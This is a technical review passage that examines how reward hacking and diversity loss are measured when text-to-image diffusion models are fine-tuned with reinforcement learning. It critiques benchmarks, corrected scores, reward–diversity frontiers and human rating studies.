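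| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 | Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 + CLIP | D2-Align, HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity similarity (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.276 | 0.251 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.253 |
| Layout dispersion | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.506 | 0.636 |
| Tonal variance | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.316 | 0.412 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 | 1.744 | 1.771 |
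| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.246 |
| Q-Align | 4.922 | 4.969 | 4.950 | 4.969 |
| DeQA | 4.456 | 4.432 | 4.454 | 4.484 |
| Aesthetic | 6.417 | 5.888 | 6.060 | 6.450 |
| CLIP score | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.317 | 0.323 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 | 0.636 |

With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, Flow-GRPO lowered style coverage by 75%, tonal variance by 59% and layout dispersion by 31%, and raised the average similarity between faces (IDS) by 40%. These percentages are not on a common scale. For example, the 40% rise in face similarity becomes a 15% fall when expressed as a distance, since $1 - \text{IDS}$ went from 0.720 to 0.609.

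A paper that held out only ImageReward, PickScore, Q-Align and DeQA for evaluation would have found almost nothing wrong. ImageReward and Q-Align rose slightly, PickScore hardly moved, and DeQA fell by 0.024 on its five-point scale. But the CLIP score fell from 0.315 to 0.283, the aesthetic score fell by about half a point, and GenEval fell from 0.663 to 0.517, a drop far too large to be noise.

Measures of whether an image matches its prompt gave the clearest warnings, although neither the CLIP score nor GenEval fell in every earlier PickScore run.

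### Lost variety or ignored keywords

A generator can get a low score on DivGenBench because it ignores the keywords. If prompts for low-key, black-and-white and neon pictures all produce the same bright image, tonal variance will be low because the generator failed to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of whether a generator can follow diverse, explicit instructions.

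Their other results fit this explanation fairly well. The drops in GenEval and CLIP score suggest worse prompt following, as do some of the sample images. Given a prompt for a very dark picture of a room with a shelf, the generators trained with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both produced a room that was not dark.

Ignored keywords still make images more alike across prompts, and users who try one style after another will notice. But the distinction between ignored keywords and lost variety matters for measurement. A good checker that looks at one image at a time can detect whether a picture is dark, so its average score would reveal ignored keywords but not a loss of variety.

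The layout result is the best evidence that variety was lost as well. Layout dispersion compares images for the same prompt, so a generator can't lower it merely by treating different prompts alike. However, inconsistent counting raises the score. If one image has three boats and another has five, their similarity is at most 3/5, even when three of the boats are in exactly the same places. Better counting could therefore lower layout dispersion. That seems unlikely to explain the result here, since the overall GenEval score, which includes counting, fell in the same run.

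Style coverage is harder to interpret. It counts individual paintings, so it depends on both how many movements the generator can imitate and how much its pictures vary within each one. A generator that followed all 27 style keywords perfectly but painted each style in only one way might reach only a few dozen paintings and get a very low score.

A high score is ambiguous too, because none of the four formulas checks whether an image has the requested attribute. If a generator answered every request for Rococo with Cubism and vice versa, its style coverage could stay the same. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault, over-diversification, in which a generator changes a person's demographic attributes even though the prompt specified them. Its benchmark, DivBench, tests for both over-diversification and too little diversity. In DivGenBench,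 over-diversification could improve the identity score, since random changes of age or ethnicity would probably make the faces less alike.

Chen and colleagues' images would allow a more direct test. The style measure already finds the nearest WikiArt painting for each image, and those paintings are labeled by movement. One could count how often the movement matches the keyword, then measure variety only among the matching images. For tone, one could compare the average brightness of images from the "dimly lit" prompts with that of images from the bright ones. If the averages are close, the generator is ignoring the keyword. If they remain far apart but the images for each keyword have become more alike, the generator has lost variety.

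Repeated attempts give further information. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) applies pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ images satisfies a prompt, to the automatic checks in benchmarks such as GenEval. It also measures within-prompt diversity with CLIP vectors. If a single image succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

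Suppose one generator succeeds half the time on every style keyword, while another always succeeds on half the keywords and never on the rest. Both average 50% with one image per prompt. With eight images per prompt, counting a prompt as a success if at least one image succeeds, the first averages 99.6% and the second still averages 50%. Making this comparison on DivGenBench would show whether Flow-GRPO had made Fauvism unavailable or only less likely.

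### Adding CLIP to the reward

The second Flow-GRPO run supports the view that ignored keywords explain a good part of the collapse. Adding a reward for matching the prompt raised the CLIP score to slightly above its starting value and recovered 82% of the drop in GenEval. It also recovered 62% to 67% of the drops in style coverage, layout dispersion and tonal variance. Identity similarity ended at 0.276, about the same as the base model's 0.280.

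Style coverage was still 26% lower than the base model's, and tonal variance was 23% lower. The CLIP score, which is now a training reward, has recovered but does not reflect these losses.

Some of the recovery may come from weaker optimization of HPSv2.1, whose score rose 58% as much in the combined run as in the run on HPSv2.1 alone. But style coverage fell only 34% as much, so adding CLIP apparently did more than weaken that optimization.

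The same change did not work as well for DanceGRPO. Identity similarity fell from 0.348 to 0.252 and tonal variance rose from 0.259 to 0.344, but style coverage dropped from 0.130 to 0.108. The CLIP score fell from 0.293 to 0.286, even though it was now part of the reward. This suggests either that HPSv2.1 dominated the combined reward or that results vary a lot between runs. The published tables have no error margins, so it is hard to tell which.

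### The unreported KL weight

These results are relevant to the claim of "very little reward hacking" only if the Flow-GRPO baseline had a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues do not give a weight for this penalty. They say they took the settings from "a stable PickScore training configuration" and trained for 300 steps to match DanceGRPO.

That description leaves several possibilities. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues set the penalty weight $\beta$ to 0.01 for PickScore, but they were training SD3.5-M. They later released separate PickScore configurations for FLUX.1-dev. In their code instructions, they also advise anyone adding a new generator to start with $\beta = 0$ and check that the reward rises. A researcher following the released material could therefore train with or without a penalty.

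If the penalty weight was zero, the experiment measures a collapse that *Flow-GRPO* had already described for PickScore, and shows that it also happens with another reward and base model. If the weight was 0.01, the experiment is strong evidence that the recommended penalty can fail badly within 300 steps. The collapse was so severe that a very weak penalty, or none, seems more likely, but this is only a guess. Even with a penalty, a weight tuned for PickScore might not suit HPSv2.1.

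Chen and colleagues criticize the KL penalty for needing manual tuning and point out that *Flow-GRPO* does not evaluate diversity quantitatively. Running their benchmark at three or four penalty weights would have tested the first criticism and supplied the missing diversity measurements.

### D2-Align's results on its own benchmark

D2-Align changes the reward so that it favors glossy images less. The idea came from an observation about prompts: adding the word "realistic" lowers the HPSv2.1 score of an overly glossy picture. D2-Align looks for a similar correction among all possible vectors, without restricting it to words. Let $e_{\text{text}}$ be HPSv2.1's vector for the prompt and $b$ the correction. The method computes

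$$e_{\pm} = \text{normalize}(e_{\text{text}} \pm b), \qquad \tilde{e} = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

with $\omega = 1.5$, and the new reward is the cosine similarity between $\tilde{e}$ and the image's vector. In the first stage, the generator stays frozen while 3,000 training steps adjust $b$ so that the generator's own images score as highly as possible. In the second stage, $b$ stays fixed and the generator trains on the new reward for 20 steps. Those steps pass the reward's gradient directly into the generator, so their number is not comparable with Flow-GRPO's 300.

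The first stage fits $b$ to images from the base FLUX.1-dev model. The corrected reward therefore probably favors the kinds of pictures that model already makes, which could restrain training in roughly the way a KL penalty does.

With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, D2-Align scored better than the base model on all four measures of variety. Its style coverage was 0.253, 41% above the base model's. It is unclear from the scores alone whether this came from more variety within each style or from following the keywords more closely.

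These results warrant caution because Chen and colleagues designed both D2-Align and the benchmark that ranks it first. They chose the dimensions, retrained the baselines themselves, and selected $\omega$ after comparing several values, while Flow-GRPO ran with borrowed settings. However, their training did not reward any of the four measures or use the tools behind them, so the test is more independent of training than the one in *GARDO*. They also had people judge the variety of the images, and those choices broadly agreed with the benchmark.

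One pair of generators can be compared at equal reward. D2-Align trained on HPSv2.1 and Flow-GRPO trained on HPSv2.1 plus CLIP both scored 0.343 on HPSv2.1 and 0.636 on GenEval. D2-Align had nearly twice the style coverage (0.253 against 0.133) and was more varied on the other three measures. The equal GenEval scores mean the two generators are equally good at placing and counting objects, so poorer prompt following in general can't easily explain the gap. Flow-GRPO could still be worse at following style keywords, which GenEval does not test.

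The supplement to the conference version of *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the correction alone by adding it to DanceGRPO. Adding the correction raised style coverage from 0.130 to 0.205, tonal variance from 0.259 to 0.437 and GenEval from 0.522 to 0.641. But it also lowered HPSv2.1 from 0.361 to 0.319, only 0.009 above the base model, so much of the preserved variety may come from optimizing the original reward less strongly.

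## Scores and curves that combine reward with its side effects

Some papers report a generator's reward together with what it cost in quality or variety, either in a single corrected score or as a curve of reward against diversity. (The averaged overall score for FLUX.1-dev's quality and variety was another such combination, and it changed with the methods being compared.)

### A reward that favors big letters

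In *GDRO* (CVPR 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues propose a corrected score. In the abstract, they warn of a "reward hacking trap" that can mislead evaluation. They trained FLUX.1-dev on text rendering and on GenEval, and compared Flow-GRPO with their own method, which learns from images generated in advance.

Reward hacking is easiest to see in text rendering, where a text-recognition program supplies the reward. In one example, legible lettering scored only 0.50 out of 1 because it was slanted. Flow-GRPO enlarged and straightened the words, which raised the reward to 1.0 but crowded out the rest of the picture. In another image, a map became a giant banner.

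Wang and colleagues also asked 21 people to compare images from the base FLUX.1-dev model and three trained models. The trained models had text rewards of 0.87, 0.87 and 0.95, yet 83% of the votes on text accuracy were for a tie. On overall quality, the model with the highest reward received only 8% of the votes, compared with 33% for the base model.

### How the corrected score works

The correction uses UnifiedReward, which rates each image from 1 to 5 for alignment with the prompt, coherence and style. For text rendering, $\hat{u}$ is the average of the three ratings, $r$ is the ordinary reward, and

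$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r\,(\hat{u} - 3) + 0.2$$

| Model | Text reward $r$ | Alignment | Coherence | Style | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.584 | 3.257 | 3.762 | 3.258 | 0.449 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.871 | 3.288 | 3.734 | 3.177 | 0.548 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.954 | 3.116 | 3.714 | 3.053 | 0.481 |
| GDRO, step 300 | 0.872 | 3.276 | 3.743 | 3.237 | 0.570 |

At step 160 of the Flow-GRPO run, the three ratings average 3.400, so the corrected score is $0.871 \times 0.400 + 0.2 = 0.548$. By step 400 the reward has risen to 0.954, but the average rating has fallen to 3.295, and the corrected score is $0.954 \times 0.295 + 0.2 = 0.481$. The ordinary reward ranks the later model first, and the corrected score ranks it well below the earlier one. (For GDRO, the formula gives 0.565 from the published ratings, not 0.570. GDRO still comes first.)

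The corrected score is useful for choosing settings. When Wang and colleagues weakened GDRO's pull towards the base model, the text reward reached about 0.85 by around step 100, but the corrected score was falling quickly.

The 0.2 only makes the charts easier to draw and doesn't affect any ranking. The 3 matters much more, because it sets how much reward a loss of quality cancels. Near step 160, a drop of 0.01 in the average rating cancels a gain of about 0.022 in text reward. If the formula subtracted 1, the bottom of the rating scale, instead of 3, the step-400 model would score higher. The ranking of the two checkpoints flips when the subtracted constant is about 2.2.

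Wang and colleagues chose 3 because the average rating mostly falls between 3 and 4. If a generator's average fell below 3, a higher reward would lower its corrected score. At a rating of 2.9, for example, raising the reward from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the corrected score from 0.15 to 0.11.

They also use the peak of the corrected score to mark where Flow-GRPO's reward hacking begins. But the score can keep rising while quality falls, as long as the reward rises fast enough. By step 160, the average rating had already fallen from 3.426 to 3.400, while the corrected score was far above its starting value. The peak is better understood as the point where further training stops being worthwhile, given how the formula weighs reward against quality.

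### The kind of hacking the correction assumes

The formula assumes that reward hacking lowers UnifiedReward's ratings. But on GenEval, one of the three ratings, alignment, rose from 3.297 for the base model to 3.446 for the Flow-GRPO checkpoint that Wang and colleagues call severely hacked. That checkpoint's images were almost flat drawings. GenEval prompts name only objects and their attributes, so a drawing with no other detail can match them perfectly.

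Wang and colleagues therefore left alignment out of the GenEval correction. With only the coherence and style ratings, the severely hacked model scores 0.464, about the same as the base model's 0.465. Adding alignment would raise the hacked model's score to 0.509 and lower the base model's to 0.438, making the hacked model look like a large improvement.

Leaving alignment out was sensible, but the choice depended on already knowing which checkpoints were bad. Someone training on a new reward would have to inspect the images before deciding which ratings to include in the correction.

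The formula would probably fail for a model trained on a preference scorer. In *Flow-GRPO*, the PickScore run that collapsed into a single style had a higher UnifiedReward score than the base model, 3.57 against 3.33. If the three ratings rose in the same way, $\hat{u} - 3$ would grow by about 70%, and the correction would raise the collapsed model's score.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects the trend of hacking but can't measure its degree precisely. They report the group size, batch size and learning rate for the Flow-GRPO runs but no KL weight, so it is unclear whether the results apply to the KL-penalized training behind the claim of "very little reward hacking".

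### Drawing a reward–diversity frontier

A single score has to fix how much diversity a point of reward is worth. A frontier leaves that choice to the reader. To draw one, researchers save checkpoints during training, measure the reward $r$ and diversity $d$ of each, and plot them as points. They can also vary a setting, such as the KL weight, and plot one point per run. One point dominates another if

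$$r' \ge r \quad \text{and} \quad d' \ge d, \quad \text{with at least one of them strictly greater}$$

The frontier consists of the points that no other point dominates. At a given reward, the method with the higher frontier is better.

Comparing the diversity of methods at equal reward is fairer than comparing it after equal numbers of training steps. Suppose two methods lose diversity in the same way as they learn, with diversity $d = 0.65 - 0.25g$, where $g$ is the share of the possible reward gain achieved. At step 500, the faster method has $g = 0.8$ and a diversity of 0.45, while the slower one has $g = 0.4$ and a diversity of 0.55. The slower method's diversity is 22% higher at that step only because it has gained less reward, and it will also fall to 0.45 when the method reaches $g = 0.8$.

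A strict frontier can still hide a decline in diversity over a long run. If the reward stays at its ceiling while diversity drops from 0.45 to 0.30, the checkpoint at 0.45 dominates all later ones, which drop off the frontier. Plotting every checkpoint in training order keeps the decline visible. Frontiers also favor methods with more checkpoints, since each extra noisy measurement is another chance to score well by luck.

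### DreamSim and the frontiers in *Reward Score Matching*

In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) show that many ways of training image generators on rewards share one mathematical form, and use this to redesign four existing methods. They plot reward against DreamSim diversity for three of the redesigns.

DreamSim joins the feature vectors of three networks (two versions of CLIP and one of DINO) and adjusts them to agree with people's judgments of which of two images looks more like a third. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues compute the diversity of $n$ images for one prompt as

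$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \lVert \mathcal{E}(x_i) - \mathcal{E}(x_j) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is DreamSim's vector for image $x$, and average the result over the prompts. For vectors of length 1, this is twice the mean cosine distance, so it has the same difficulty with clusters of near-copies.

All three frontiers use HPSv2.1 as the reward. One is for SD3.5-M, and the other two are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older diffusion model that doesn't use flow matching. Lee and colleagues report that their redesigns are no worse than the original methods on any of the three. They did not train on DreamSim, so it is a more independent measure here than DINOv3 was in *GARDO*.

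The curves are probably coarse. Lee and colleagues evaluated the SD3.5-M runs every 50 epochs for 200 epochs, and one of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs every 50 epochs for 100. If the diversity figures come from the same checkpoints, the curves have only four trained points for each SD3.5-M run and two for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 run. "No worse than the original method" also only compares the two methods, which could have the same frontier and both lose half their diversity along it.

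The choice of axis can affect the ranking. Lee and colleagues tested VGG-Flow, the original method for SD3.5-M, with and without the small auxiliary network it trains. The version with the network did slightly better when they plotted reward against drift from the base model, but the version without it did as well or slightly better when they plotted reward against DreamSim diversity. Both gaps are small, and VGG-Flow's results varied more between random seeds than those of the other methods.

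### Does a rising CLIPScore rule out hacking?

The paper gives no frontier for GenEval, its best-known reward. Lee and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on GenEval and reached a score of 0.97, using about a fifth of the estimated training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, the method they had redesigned. To check for reward hacking, they used two other models to score images generated from the GenEval test prompts.

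| Generator | GenEval | CLIPScore | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | 0.63 | 0.289 | 22.67 |
| After training on GenEval | 0.97 | 0.316 | 22.28 |

They conclude from the rise in CLIPScore that the GenEval gain "is not attributable to reward hacking". This follows only for hacking in which the generator learns patterns that fool the object detector without drawing the right objects. Such patterns would probably not have raised CLIPScore, because it is computed with a different network. GenEval scores also rose on every subtask, including counting (0.50 to 0.98) and position (0.24 to 0.98). The generator has very likely become better at drawing what the prompts specify.

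But reward hacking also includes cases where images match the prompt better but lose quality or variety, and CLIPScore provides almost no evidence that this isn't happening. Wang and colleagues excluded the alignment rating because it rose as GenEval training went wrong. In *GARDO*'s unpenalized GenEval run, CLIPScore also rose slightly while HPSv3 fell sharply. Prompt match is about as likely to rise when the pictures are turning into flat drawings as when they are not.

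PickScore rose early in training and declined later, ending 0.39 below the base model. Lee and colleagues explain that PickScore also measures visual appeal, whereas GenEval gives higher scores to "simple and unambiguous images" that its detector recognizes easily. This is plausible, since other researchers who trained on an object detector also got plain scenes. But if the reward pushes the generator towards less appealing pictures, that is reward hacking in the wider sense, so the explanation does not show that the decline is harmless.

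Their more modest conclusion, that the generator did not collapse catastrophically, is well supported for image quality. The fall of 0.39 is about a third of the fall in *Flow-GRPO*'s unpenalized GenEval run, although that study used DrawBench prompts. Damage on unrelated prompts could be larger, as it was for FLUX2-9B in *Flow-DPPO*. The paper reports no diversity figures for this run, so it provides no evidence about whether diversity collapsed.

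A simple test would compare PickScore before and after training, using only images that GenEval's rules accept. If these images score lower after training, the generator is producing worse pictures of the right objects.

Lee and colleagues could not compare their images with those of the baseline, TempFlow-GRPO, because nobody had kept its original checkpoints. They lacked the resources to rerun the training, so they took the baseline's reward curve from a figure in the earlier paper. Their largest reduction in training compute is therefore based on a comparison of reward alone. They write in the limitations section that their redesigns do not eliminate reward hacking.

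### Diversity collapse in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*

The title of *Beyond the Dirac Delta* refers to a distribution that puts all its probability on one point. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the KL weight approaches zero, the optimal generator for a prompt produces only the image with the highest reward. The proof assumes that there is a single best image, which is reasonable for a preference score with many decimal places. Under GenEval's rules, very many images earn full marks. If $S$ is the set of those images, the same formula leads to

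$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} p^*(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)} \quad \text{for } x \text{ in } S$$

which is the base model with its failures removed. A rule-based reward therefore doesn't make a total collapse optimal, and any collapse during such training must come from the training process itself.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SD3.5-M on PickScore and HPSv2. They report DreamSim and CLIP distances, a Vendi score, and recall. Recall is the share of the base model's images that lie close to at least one image from the trained generator in a feature space. Their own method, DRIFT, adds a diversity bonus to training. They rescale the rewards in the table from 0 to 1, so these can't be compared with PickScores from other studies.

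| Base model | Training on PickScore | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.265 | 0.748 | 1.000 | 78.96 |
| | GRPO | 0.593 | 0.380 | 0.199 | 36.90 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.415 | 0.295 | 43.73 |
| | GARDO | 0.618 | 0.457 | 0.267 | 42.13 |
| | DRIFT | 0.919 | 0.570 | 0.297 | 44.89 |
| SD3.5-M | None | 0.173 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 72.72 |
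| | GRPO | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.069 | 36.24 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.741 | 0.401 | 0.083 | 39.08 |
| | GARDO | 0.854 | 0.444 | 0.139 | 43.05 |
| | DRIFT | 0.913 | 0.469 | 0.172 | 44.04 |

DRIFT has a higher reward than the other trained models in the table and more diversity on every measure shown. On SD3.5-M, however, its DreamSim diversity is still 27% lower than the base model's, and its Vendi score is 39% lower. A frontier is needed to compare GRPO with and without the KL penalty on Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the unpenalized model has a higher reward and the penalized one has more diversity.

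A Vendi score cannot exceed the number of images it is computed on, so the base models' scores of above 70 must pool images from different prompts, which have only 40 images each. Recall measures similarity to the base model as much as variety. For example, CADS, which adds noise to the prompt's representation during generation, raised SD3.5-M's DreamSim diversity to 0.687, but its recall was only 0.696.

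DRIFT's lead is largest on DreamSim diversity, the measure it trained on. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it beats penalized GRPO by 37% in DreamSim diversity, 30% in CLIP diversity, 3% in Vendi score and 1% in recall. With HPSv2 as the reward, DRIFT is ahead of a rival method, DiverseGRPO, on reward and DreamSim but has a lower Vendi score, 45.93 against 48.66. DRIFT would therefore dominate DiverseGRPO on a frontier that plots reward against DreamSim, but not on one that uses the Vendi score instead.

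The size of DRIFT's lead also depends on the prompts. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 common animals and SD3.5-M on more complex scenes, and evaluated both on 40 prompts. When they extended the SD3.5-M test to 200 prompts, DRIFT's advantage over GARDO in DreamSim diversity shrank from 6% to 2%. Its reward was still clearly higher, at 0.935 against GARDO's 0.844.

Two checkpoints almost never have exactly the same reward. For their comparison at equal reward, Liu and colleagues chose DRIFT checkpoints with slightly more reward than the baseline's, which puts DRIFT at a slight disadvantage if diversity falls as reward rises. They report that DRIFT has 9% to 43% more diversity at equal reward, and 60% to 66% more reward at equal diversity. The reward percentages depend on the scale's zero point. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is a gain of 60%, but if the zero point were 0.5 lower,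 the same rise would be from 1.0 to 1.3, a gain of 30%.

### What a frontier can't detect

A frontier has the limitations of both metrics on its axes. If training makes hands worse and PickScore isn't sensitive to hand quality, the reward axis will not show the damage, and DreamSim might even count the malformed hands as extra diversity. DreamSim diversity also compares only images for the same prompt, so it doesn't detect when images for different prompts become more alike.

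Adding axes for deformities and across-prompt variety would help, but it would make a clear winner less likely. If two methods were equally likely to score better on each of $k$ unrelated measures, the chance that one beat the other on all of them would be $2^{1-k}$, which is one half for two measures and 1 in 32 for six.

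## Visual inspection and human raters

Researchers have to choose every automatic measure in advance, including the axes of a frontier. A person looking through a trained generator's images can notice a fault that nobody planned to measure. Researchers found repeated faces, oversized lettering and deformed limbs this way. But a paper can print only a few dozen images, and its authors usually choose them. User studies cover more images, though in many of them raters only choose which single picture looks best.

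### Color and brightness in *Pref-GRPO*

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on several rewards and inspected the images during training. With the preference scorer HPS as the reward, the colors became oversaturated from around step 160, while the reward was still rising. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually darkened. This problem appeared more slowly than the oversaturation under HPS, and they do not report the step at which it began. Adding a CLIP score to HPS reduced the oversaturation but did not remove it.

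The table compares these visible changes with the trained models' scores. UniGenBench, a benchmark from the same paper, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether images follow 600 detailed prompts.

| Training reward | Visible change | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | – | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
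| HPS | Oversaturated | 58.77 | 59.31 | 3.09 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS + CLIP | Less oversaturated | 61.81 | 64.85 | 3.08 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | Darker | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, as win rates | Less dark | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |

Under HPS, all four quality scores rose, and only the two measures of prompt following fell. The largest drop on UniGenBench was in style, from 83.90 to 75.20, perhaps because saturated colors do not suit many of the styles in the prompts. Under UnifiedReward, every score in the table rose, including both measures of prompt following, so no one could have detected the darkening from these scores.

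The last row uses the same scorer, but each image's reward is the share of the other seven images in its group that it outscores. Wang and colleagues found that this made the dark look much less pronounced. Yet the two UnifiedReward runs differ by only 0.01 in ImageReward and 0.04 in aesthetic score, so these scores barely distinguish two generators whose images look different.

It is less clear whether the darkening was harmful. The darker generator followed prompts better than the base model, and some people may like darker pictures. Wang and colleagues relied on their own judgment in calling the dark and oversaturated images worse. Their five human annotators instead checked 400 of the benchmark's yes-or-no judgments, and Gemini agreed with the annotators' majority 83% of the time.

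Inspection may be most valuable for finding out what to measure. Once someone has noticed a change in saturation or brightness, a program can easily compute the averages for thousands of images at every checkpoint, which would replace "around step 160" with a curve.

### What twelve images can miss

A color shift that affects every image will be visible in a figure of almost any size. A failure that affects only some prompts is much easier to miss. Suppose that it affects 5% of prompts, and that a figure shows one image for each of 12 prompts chosen at random. The chance that the figure contains no affected prompt is

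$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

so a reader is more likely than not to see nothing wrong. A figure would need 59 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Conversely, twelve faultless images rule out only failure rates above about 22% at the usual 95% confidence level, because $0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$.

This assumes that the reader spots every failure in the figure. If a reader glancing quickly catches only half of them, the chance of noticing none rises to $0.975^{12} \approx 0.74$. Such cases are plausible, since *Flow-GRPO* acknowledges that reward hacking still occurred occasionally on certain prompts, even with the KL penalty.

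The calculation also assumes random prompts, but researchers often choose theirs by hand. If 30% of a generator's images are visibly flawed, someone who makes 24 images has a 99% chance of getting at least twelve good ones to show in a figure. Selection can also exaggerate a problem, since researchers proposing a remedy have a reason to show prompts on which the older method looks especially bad. Fixing the prompts and seeds before training would prevent both kinds of selection.

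A figure with one seed per prompt cannot show within-prompt diversity. Showing four seeds for each of three prompts takes the same space and gives the reader 18 same-prompt pairs to compare, but with only three prompts, the chance of missing the 5% failure rises to 86%. Showing both local failures and variety therefore requires two figures or a large online gallery.

The layout of a figure affects what readers notice. Placing each image from the trained model beside the base model's image for the same prompt and seed makes changes in color or detail easy to see. But it also draws attention away from similarities between images for different prompts, which are easier to see when one model's images are grouped together.

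Chen and colleagues use the second layout for their opening figure, in which the faces from older methods look strikingly alike. However, three of the four prompts for those faces specify a Middle Eastern woman, so the faces should look somewhat alike. Readers need to see the prompts to judge how much variety to expect.

Sample images in a figure, such as those in *Flow-GRPO*, can show a complete collapse but easily hide a partial loss of variety. Tan and colleagues illustrate collapse with obviously similar portraits and living rooms from Flow-GRPO. One version of their paper measures variety on 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The Vendi score, an effective number of distinct images, is 5.14 in DINO features for FLUX.1-dev, 2.82 after Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, and 3.64 with one. Even with the penalty, the effective number of images is 29% lower than for FLUX.1-dev.

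That 29% loss is much larger than the 6% in the version of the paper that used 30 images for each of 400 prompts. The quality scores of these three models are identical in both versions, so the difference probably comes from how Tan and colleagues measured diversity. The 29% is the more credible measure of within-prompt diversity, because the diversity scores behind it are plausible for a single prompt and those in the other version were not. The larger loss weakens the case that a KL penalty preserves diversity, but only for the weak penalty that Tan and colleagues used.

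### Votes for the best single image

Asking people to vote removes some of the researchers' discretion. Chen and colleagues ran two user studies comparing their own training method, D2-Align, with the base FLUX.1-dev model and three other training methods, DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO. One study measured preference and the other diversity, with 20 evaluators in each.

The preference study compared D2-Align with four other methods on 100 random prompts from the dataset behind HPSv2. Each method generated one image per prompt, using the same seed. Evaluators saw the images in random order, without knowing which method had made them. They chose the best image for detail, color and match to the prompt, and the one they preferred overall. D2-Align received 61.7% of the votes for detail, 29.0% for color, 52.2% for match to the prompt and 48.2% overall. Five equally good methods would get about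 20% each.

The votes are good evidence that people like D2-Align's images, but they cannot measure how varied the images are. A vote share is an average over single images, like the average scores on DrawBench, so a generator that repeated its best image for every seed would win at least as many votes.

An evaluator might tire of a style that recurs across 100 prompts and start voting against it. But the questions are about the pictures on the screen, and a vote for another method would not show why the evaluator chose it.

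### Votes on sets of images

The diversity study avoided this problem by showing evaluators sets of images. Chen and colleagues took 20 templates for each of DivGenBench's four dimensions (identity, style, layout and tone), which gave 80 sets. Each set contained images for varied prompts, such as requests for different art movements. Evaluators chose the model whose images best reflected the requested diversity and avoided repetition.

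D2-Align received the most votes on every dimension, including 35.2% for identity and 37.3% for style. Flow-GRPO received 8.6% for style, and the base model received 18.2%. For tone, D2-Align received 33.7%, the base model 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. Raters therefore noticed the collapse that DivGenBench's automatic scores had indicated.

The evidence that D2-Align is more varied than the base model is weaker. If all 20 evaluators voted on all 20 sets for tone, there were 400 votes, and D2-Align's lead of 7.0 percentage points is about 1.8 standard errors. The uncertainty is larger if evaluators tended to agree on the same sets. Flow-GRPO's deficit of 19.0 points is nearly 7 standard errors on the same basis, so this added uncertainty is much less likely to account for it.

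First-choice votes also do not measure how much variety a generator has lost. A method that came a close second on every set would receive no votes. The question did not separate two faults, since a model could lose because its images were repetitive or because it ignored the requested styles. The automatic scores in DivGenBench have the same ambiguity, so their agreement with people's votes does not show which fault was responsible.

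In the user study by Tan and colleagues, participants favored PEC on diversity, but they were comparing it with an unpenalized run, so the result cannot show whether a KL penalty would have been enough.

### Why raters need a named attribute

Even the question "which set is more diverse?" can be ambiguous. If one set shows roses in eight colors and another shows eight kinds of red flower, the first varies more in color and the second in species, so two careful raters could give opposite answers.

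*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, from Google DeepMind, tested how much this matters. The researchers generated 240 images for ten pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as flowers and color, and assembled sets in which they knew what varied. Raters compared two sets and could call either one more diverse, call them equal, or decline to answer.

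When the instructions did not name the attribute, raters gave the expected answer 30.0% of the time for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight, about what guessing would achieve. Naming the attribute raised these rates to 82.5% and 53.3%. For sets of eight, accuracy rose to 77.9% when raters also had to count the different values of the attribute in each set before answering.

The low figures mean that a general question about diversity mixes judgments of different things, not that people cannot see variety. The researchers marked answers against an attribute they had in mind, and a rater who did not know it could reasonably choose the eight kinds of flower. Similarly, if reinforcement learning made a generator's lighting uniform but left its compositions varied, some raters might judge the lighting and others the compositions.

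Counting also revealed a flaw in one of the test sets. It was supposed to show chairs in eight materials, but every rater counted only three or four. Some of the materials looked alike in the pictures, so the raters were probably right.

### What the full protocol requires

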